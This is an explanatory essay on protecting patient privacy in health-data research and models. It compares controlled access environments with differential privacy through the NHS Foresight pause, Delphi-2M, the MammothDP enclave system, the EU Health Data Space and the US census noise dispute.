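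On 29 May 2025 the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England had paused development by 4 June. The committee complained that nobody had told it that family doctors' records, collected for Covid research, were being used to train the model. RCGP (2025) quotes the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, who wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

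The researchers respond that they were studying the direct and indirect effects of Covid. medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator in July, citing an announcement that had promised predictions of heart attacks and new diagnoses across England. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the regulator found that NHS England was responsible for the data and accepted its assurance that Foresight was a Covid project.

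NHS England describes the approval process as rigorous and says members of the public took part. medConfidential objects that Foresight never went to NHS England's independent advisory group on data. Other projects from the same programme went to the group after the pause, and most had to improve their applications. If medConfidential is right, skipping that step may have saved the team time at first, but the project has been on hold for more than a year.

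The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they explain that before the pause they had trained several versions, generated predictions and calculated overall accuracy, but hadn't yet asked to export any figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Foresight beats the simpler method. medConfidential asks how NHS England could then write that the model "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which is a fair objection to the word "demonstrates". medConfidential also suggests that somebody may have bypassed the output check, but the announcement is weak evidence of that, because people can write a hopeful announcement without having any results.

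Differential privacy wouldn't have settled the dispute with the GPs. If doctors supplied records only for Covid research, adding noise during training doesn't authorize other uses. Keeping the model in the environment also made the pause effective, since NHS England couldn't have recalled published weights. But a table of accuracy figures can't leave the environment either, even though it would probably reveal nothing about any patient.

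### Delphi-2M and the problem of outside tests

Delphi-2M does a similar job, and researchers trained it on data from far fewer people, about 400,000 UK Biobank participants (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing single-disease models. The researchers then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its weights.

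The Danish test is valuable because a model can learn patterns that are specific to one dataset. UK Biobank's participants are volunteers who don't represent Britain as a whole, and the researchers found that Delphi-2M had picked up biases from its training data. If it also predicts well for Danes, at least some of what it learned is about disease in general.

Such a test requires the model and the foreign records to be in the same place. Foresight can't leave NHS England's environment, so another country would have to send its patients' records to England, which few countries would agree to do. NHS England lists testing in other nations among the team's aims, but the current rules make this difficult. Foresight was trained on data from about 140 times as many people as Delphi-2M, but outsiders know much less about how well it works.

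medConfidential thinks that a model like Foresight has no need to leave. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it argues that researchers can do all their safety testing inside the environment and then release what they have learned. Its example is RECOVERY, the British trial which showed that the drug dexamethasone helped some groups of Covid patients. Doctors could read that finding, question it and prescribe differently. They can't do that with a file of several gigabytes that may contain patients' data.

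This would work well for a researcher who wants to know whether a drug raises the risk of heart failure, but badly for a prediction tool, which is useful only if a doctor can run it on the next patient. No written summary can replace a model that combines hundreds of facts about a person to estimate her risk of 1,500 diseases. medConfidential would reply that such a tool shouldn't replace a doctor's judgement anyway. That may be true, but it's an objection to using the tool in medicine, and it would apply equally to a model that leaked no personal data.

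### Waiting, paperwork and unequal access

Other problems arise before anyone trains a model. A review of British health data published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) describes "widespread" frustration in the health service, universities, charities and industry about data that people could use but can't get. It also says that access has worsened in some respects since the pandemic. According to medConfidential, Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of HDR UK, told a parliamentary committee that several emergency measures had improved access, but that officials had since withdrawn some of them despite clear benefits.

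medConfidential's answer is that heart disease and dementia, however serious, aren't emergencies like Covid, and that patients were promised a limited use. That answers the case for keeping emergency powers. It doesn't make the ordinary process any faster. The complaints themselves come mostly from people who want more data, so they are better evidence of frustration than of how long anyone waits.

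Requests to UK Biobank's helpdesk give a rough measure of the paperwork. In a normal week before the closure, researchers sent about 750 requests. Roughly 390 of them were about getting or paying for access, with about 35% of all requests concerning applications and registration and 17% concerning contracts and payments. Another 15% were about the data and 8% about the platform.

The burden is heavier for small institutions. A large university can employ people to negotiate contracts, file annual reports and track which projects have deleted their data. At a small college, the researcher probably does this herself. Large teams also attract computing help more easily, as Foresight's did from Amazon. A group with an equally good idea but no such partner has to use whatever processors the environment already has.

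Some researchers can't get access no matter how well they prepare, because NIH bars institutions in what the US government calls "countries of concern" from its restricted data, regardless of the institution's own record. If a hospital instead publishes a model trained with differential privacy, a clinic anywhere can download it the same day without an application or a contract. Differential privacy makes the model less accurate, but under controlled access the clinic might not have a model at all.

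### Ways to reduce the cost

Supporters of controlled access accept many of these complaints but blame them on how institutions run it. One remedy is to stop negotiating every contract from scratch. HDR UK's *Impact Assessment Collated Case Studies* (2025) describes a standard access agreement for secure environments across the UK, meant to shorten the time between a project's approval and the researcher's first login. The agreement wouldn't shorten the approval process itself.

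Goldacre and Morley's plan for a few shared environments with faster approval would go further. Researchers could learn one system and reuse each other's code, and every environment would publish logs of its activity. But concentrating research in fewer environments means that more of it stops when one closes, as UK Biobank did. A country that follows their advice needs a way to keep at least some work going during a security review.

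Dummy data like OpenSAFELY's would help a little during a closure. A student locked out of UK Biobank could have used them to finish her code, but she would still have had no results for her thesis.

More realistic synthetic records might produce results too. Delphi-2M can generate medical histories for people who don't exist, and its developers trained models only on these histories. *Federated Timeline Synthesis* (2025) proposes a similar method for hospitals that can't share data. Each hospital trains a generator on its own patients' records, and the synthetic histories from all the hospitals are used to train one shared model. The paper tests the method on openly available hospital records, comparing models trained on synthetic histories with models trained on real ones, and concludes that it is useful where researchers can't get the data directly.

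But the generator was trained on real patients' records. If it has memorised an unusual history, it may reproduce that history in the artificial records, so staff have to examine its output before release as carefully as they would examine a model.

The remaining option is to let people use a model without giving them its weights. Geneticists already use a similar service, called an imputation server. A cheap genetic test reads only some of the positions at which people's DNA differs. The server compares the result with a large collection of complete genomes and fills in the likely values at the other positions. Researchers benefit from restricted genomes without seeing them. On one server, run for a programme called TOPMed, they upload their data to a secure environment and receive encrypted results. The server deletes the data after seven days and has defences against certain attacks.

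NIH doesn't currently let approved users build their own servers from its restricted data. In a draft policy, it asks whether to allow this on three conditions. The server would have to protect the underlying genomes from disclosure and known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and be funded or operated by NIH or another federal agency. The last condition would exclude a university that wanted to pay for a server itself.

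If a hospital hosted its heart-failure model in the same way, clinics would have to send it their patients' details and rely on it to keep the service running. If the hospital shut the server as suddenly as UK Biobank shut its platform, every clinic would lose its predictions at once. A researcher who suspected the model was wrong about patients on a certain drug could send in test cases, but she couldn't inspect the model or retrain it to find out why.

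## Using both, and what decides the choice in practice

A hospital can also combine the two protections. Researchers work on exact records inside a trusted research environment, and any model that will leave it must be trained with differential privacy. Supporters of this approach point out that the records are at risk while the hospital stores and analyses them, and the model is at risk later, once outsiders can use it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024) calls protection at the first stage input privacy, which includes secure hardware, and protection at the second stage output privacy, which includes differential privacy.

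The best argument for using both is that each protects against a risk the other misses. Adding noise to UK Biobank's published results wouldn't have stopped anyone from exporting its records, and inspecting a neural network at the airlock can't show whether it has memorised a patient's data. With both in place, the reviewer at the airlock confirms that approved code produced the file at the agreed ε, which is easier than judging millions of weights.

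Using both methods means accepting the drawbacks of each. Researchers wait months for permission, work on somebody else's computer, and then release a less accurate model than they could have built. These drawbacks are serious for a hospital with 20,000 patients. But only results that go to outsiders need noise, so models trained without it can still be useful inside the controlled environment.

The combination also has a less obvious weakness. Suppose a researcher sees in the exact records that one extraordinary patient is distorting her model, and she drops a column because of him. She then trains the final version at ε = 1. The privacy proof no longer strictly holds, because it requires that she would have made the same choices without that patient. A few such choices can't reveal much of anyone's medical history to outsiders, but the hospital shouldn't tell patients that the ε guarantee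 covers the whole project.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, which entered into force in March 2025, will make controlled access compulsory for much health research. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* gives March 2027 and March 2029 as the main dates when the regulation's provisions start to apply, and most of the rules on research apply from March 2029.

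Under these rules, public authorities called health data access bodies decide who may use patients' records. A researcher gets anonymised data if that is enough for her purpose. Otherwise she gets records with a code in place of the name, and only the access body or a trusted third party can reverse the code. She has to work in a secure processing environment, where only people named in her permit can log in. The access body keeps logs for at least a year and reviews every download to make sure no personal data leave. A platform without an airlock, like UK Biobank's in April 2026, wouldn't comply.

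The maximum fine for taking personal data out or trying to identify a patient is €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. An access body can also seek to exclude the offender for up to five years. Each country decides whether public bodies, such as many university hospitals, can be fined.

Researchers may still wait eight months for data, even if everyone is on time. The access body normally has three months to decide, the hospital then has three months to hand over the data, and the access body has two more months to make the data available. A researcher who needs only a table can ask for anonymised statistics instead, without getting access to individual records.

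Anything researchers publish must contain only anonymous data. The regulation's articles on access don't prescribe a method, so a hospital that wants to release a model can use differential privacy or try to show in some other way that the model is anonymous.

### MammothDP

*MammothDP*, a paper from researchers in Lübeck and Zurich, describes a system meant to protect both the records and the result. The records go into a secure hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that shields data from the machine's operator, and only a model with a privacy guarantee comes out. The paper cites the regulation's article on the data researchers receive, but the requirement for anonymous results is in a different article.

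The model is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree uses two yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, to sort patients into four groups. It then slightly corrects the predictions for each group to reduce the errors remaining from earlier trees. The program picks the questions at random and adds Gaussian noise to the corrections.

The guarantee covers only the finished model, but a hostile operator can also see how long the program runs. The researchers trained models at ε = 0.1 on tiny datasets that differed by one record. From running time alone, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.2% could detect the extra record 29% of the time. If the guarantee covered running time, it would limit the detection rate to about 0.22%. The datasets had only about three records each, so adding one made an unusually large difference. The difference would be much harder to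 detect with thousands of records, but the guarantee still wouldn't limit what running time reveals.

To prevent this, the program does the same work whatever the records contain. It reads every record for every tree, including those it then ignores, and follows every branch. It also avoids ordinary arithmetic on sensitive numbers, because multiplying a number very close to zero can take a processor more than 200 clock cycles instead of 4. The researchers ran a tool that searches for timing leaks and found none.

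The running time still depends on the number of patients, so the hospital adds a random number of dummy records. At the paper's settings it would add about 10,000 on average. That is a small addition to 120,000 records, but it would increase the hospital's 20,000 by half.

An operator could also restart the enclave from an old saved state in which the privacy budget is unspent. By repeating this, the operator could get the same result many times with fresh noise and average the noise away. An earlier system blocked the release of repeated results but still ran the calculations, so an attacker could time them. MammothDP registers each run on a separate security chip before the run starts. After a crash, the enclave can repeat only the same calculation with the same random numbers, so the attacker learns nothing new.

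The last problem is tuning, because standard ways to choose settings privately can double or triple ε. MammothDP fixes every setting in advance except the number of trees. After each tree, it checks the noisy total of the model's remaining errors, already calculated for training. If the predictions were too low overall and the total now clearly shows that they are too high, the systematic error has probably passed through zero, and training stops. This check causes no further privacy loss because it reuses numbers that already contain noise. The hospital still has to reserve enough privacy budget for the maximum number of trees, but with suitable accounting it can use whatever is left for other work.

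This early stopping beat a fixed number of trees on both datasets that involved predicting a quantity. On yes-or-no tasks, it helped only at small values of ε. It was also less accurate than a version whose settings the researchers chose without protecting privacy.

The paper gives exact scores only for the version without early stopping, at ε = 10. The table shows AUC, on which random guessing scores 50%.

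| Prediction | 600 trees | 6,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Late loan payment | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| High income | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Spam email | 95.2% | 97.1% |

These scores are encouraging, but ε = 10 is a hundred times the value the system is designed for, and none of the test datasets contains patients' records, so nobody knows yet how well MammothDP would predict heart failure. Speed is less of a concern. The timing protection slows training by a factor of 1.6 to 69, but training a tree on a million records still takes only about 8 seconds.

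### What an enclave changes

With ordinary central differential privacy, a cloud company that stores a hospital's exact records can read them. An enclave keeps the records encrypted in memory. Before the hospital sends any data, the enclave can also prove which program it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a further certificate, which shows that a result came from running a given program on given data.

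DuetSGX, an early proof of concept, combines the two protections. People send encrypted data to an enclave, and analysts write their questions in a special programming language. The enclave runs a question only if its software can verify that the answer will be differentially private. It adds noise once, to the final answer, so the answer is as accurate as one from a trusted collector, without anyone having to trust a collector. The automatic check also reduces the risk that an analyst makes a mistake in the privacy code.

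Patients still have to trust the company that makes the processor. In October 2025, academics demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server, such as a cloud company, extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's enclaves with cheap equipment. MammothDP's defences assume that nobody can read the enclave's memory directly, so they don't help against such an attack.

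An enclave will also run faulty code. If the privacy code adds too little noise, the certificate proves only that the faulty code ran. Using an enclave also doesn't settle whether a project is an acceptable use of the records, which was the issue in the dispute over Foresight. And if nobody can look inside, a researcher can't examine puzzling records to find out what went wrong.

### Phone makers and biobanks

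Phone makers and keyboard apps were well placed to use differential privacy because they have millions of users and repeatedly ask the same simple questions, such as which emojis are popular or which word usually comes next. Many customers don't want the company to have their exact data at all, so controls on who can access it wouldn't reassure them. Companies benefit too, because thieves can't steal and courts can't demand exact data that the companies never collected.

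These companies have so many users that they can tolerate a lot of noise. If a billion people add noise on their own phones, the company can detect only patterns that about 30,000 or more of them share, while a trusted collector could detect patterns shared by about 100. Missing a pattern shared by 20,000 people matters little to a company that wants to rank emojis. Google uses differential privacy to train the models that predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard, a task it can plan in advance and repeat.

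A biobank has far fewer people and far more facts about each of them. UK Biobank's researchers ask thousands of different questions about half a million participants, and many questions arise only after someone has seen an earlier answer. A study of a rare disease may depend on a few dozen people. A biobank also knows its researchers' names and employers and has contracts with them, so it can punish misuse in ways that a company can't when an anonymous person downloads a file. Hospitals have even fewer patients and similar reasons to prefer controlled access.

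### The fight over noise in the US census

The US Census Bureau has used both approaches, for different users. It publishes tables that anyone can download and lets approved researchers use detailed records in secure centres. The tables are hard to protect because they divide the population into very small areas.

For the censuses of 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau swapped the records of some similar households in nearby areas before making its tables. In 2019 its chief scientist announced that staff had tried to reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables. They had correctly recovered the address block, age, gender, race and ethnicity of 142 million people, 46% of the population, and used commercial data to correctly name 52 million. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance alone would produce many correct matches.

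The Bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) explains that the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress. It did add noise to the more detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts. The total ε for the data on people in the redistricting file was 17.14, far more than critics of large epsilons would accept.

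Many users still thought there was too much noise. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that early tests alarmed them, and that Alabama officials sued but the case was later dropped. States drew their districts with the noisy figures. In 2024, an independent evaluation by Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the new system's errors were similar in size to those from swapping. They were generally no larger than other census errors, but could be substantial in places with few people.

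A second lawsuit followed in September 2025, when America First Legal argued that noise and another statistical method had deprived Florida of two seats. The state totals contained no noise, so noise can't have caused such a loss. A three-judge panel dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long, though Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) describes the litigation as ongoing in June.

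By then the government had acted without the courts. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the Bureau had planned to protect the 2030 population counts for the smallest areas with formally private noise. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise, including swapping and differential privacy, from every statistical product the Bureau publishes. The Bureau must now prefer coarsening, such as rounding numbers or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

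The Department says its main aim is accuracy. Officials have also argued publicly that noise damages trust because it is hard to explain (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026). That is a fair point, since some blocks in the 2020 figures appear to have children but no adults.

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), an open letter that other leading researchers also signed, calls the order politically motivated and predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Its main example shows how coarse figures can still reveal information about a single business. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The government publishes only totals for two businesses, never a figure for one. The table shows a version of this example with invented employee counts.

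| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 42 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 50 |
| Both bottling companies | 20 |
| The two publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 38 |

Adding the breweries' 50 employees to the publicly owned businesses' 38 counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 60, so North Bend's brewery has 30 employees. Rounding every total to the nearest ten would make the answer uncertain, so the example mainly shows the weakness of merging groups without rounding. But the more rounded totals the Bureau publishes, the more an attacker can narrow the range of possible answers.

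The accuracy argument for the ban is also weaker than it sounds. A merged group's total is exact, but it gives a small community within the group no separate information about itself. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* argues that adding noise under formal privacy methods had allowed the Bureau to publish more detailed tables and be more open about the errors in them.

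The order was still in force in August, when the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explained how it would apply. The 2020 figures will not change, and the Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 to show how it might protect the 2030 census. The American Community Survey, its large annual survey, will switch fully to the permitted methods by 2029. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users complains of an indefinite delay to that survey. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders don't plan to discontinue any products.

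The order can't override the law that makes it a crime to publish data from which a person's census answers can be identified. Outside researchers who publish from the secure centres may still add noise if they state that the views are their own. If the public tables become less detailed, more researchers will probably have to apply to those centres.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The legal question in Europe is whether a model contains personal data, not whether it was trained with noise. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract contributors' data from it or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the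 developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

The Board says differential privacy can help a developer pass, as can measures against overfitting and good results in tests against attacks. It sets no maximum ε. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each patient would be strong evidence. At ε = 8, the guarantee is loose enough that a regulator would probably also want to see the results of attack tests.

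The test also depends on who can access the model. The Board contrasts a public model, open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods, with one that only an organisation's employees can use. Regulators may require less resistance to attack from the second. An organisation can therefore combine access controls with noise under the law, and a hospital that restricts access may need less noise to pass.

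In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data aren't always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. That November, the European Commission proposed putting a similar idea into data protection law. This could help a hospital that gives a model to one partner under contract, but it helps much less when the model's weights are public, because someone may already have a patient's scan or know her history.

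### The hospital's two models

Suppose the hospital builds its heart-failure model for the clinics of one health service. With only 20,000 contributors, noise at ε = 1 would greatly reduce accuracy, and the 12 patients with the rare inherited form would probably have no detectable effect on the model. The users are employees who log in under their own names and can lose their jobs for misuse. A nurse curious about a neighbour could more easily open his medical record than attack the model.

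The hospital should train this version on exact records in a secure environment, where researchers can explore unexpected results. It should keep the weights on its own server, log queries, and run attacks on the model to find exposed individuals as well as measure the average risk. If someone publishes a better attack, the hospital can withdraw the model. Light noise may still be worth testing for medical reasons, because many contributors will return to these clinics. Knolle and colleagues found that even ε = 1,000 per patient nearly removed the bias in predictions about returning contributors.

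If the hospital instead wants to publish the weights, it should train with differential privacy, with a guarantee of around ε = 1 that covers all the data from any one patient. It won't know who downloads the weights, can't punish misuse abroad and can't recall copies when attacks improve. Training one planned model is a predictable use of the data, so the hospital can set the privacy budget beforehand. It still needs a secure environment for the original records.

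A large neural network trained this way on 20,000 patients may be useless, so the hospital should first try a small model, such as MammothDP's trees. It could also work with other hospitals. Fifty hospitals of the same size would have a million patients between them. With the same guarantee and number of training steps, the noise on each number in the average gradient would be fifty times smaller. They would also have about 600 patients with the rare form instead of 12, which might be enough for a private model to learn something about it.

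If the private model is too inaccurate to be safe, the hospital can offer registered clinics predictions from its own server, which is a form of controlled access. It shouldn't raise ε until the scores look acceptable and then publish the weights. If the private model is good enough, the hospital can publish it and keep the exact model for its own health service. The exact model doesn't use any of the public privacy budget as long as nothing from it reaches the public.
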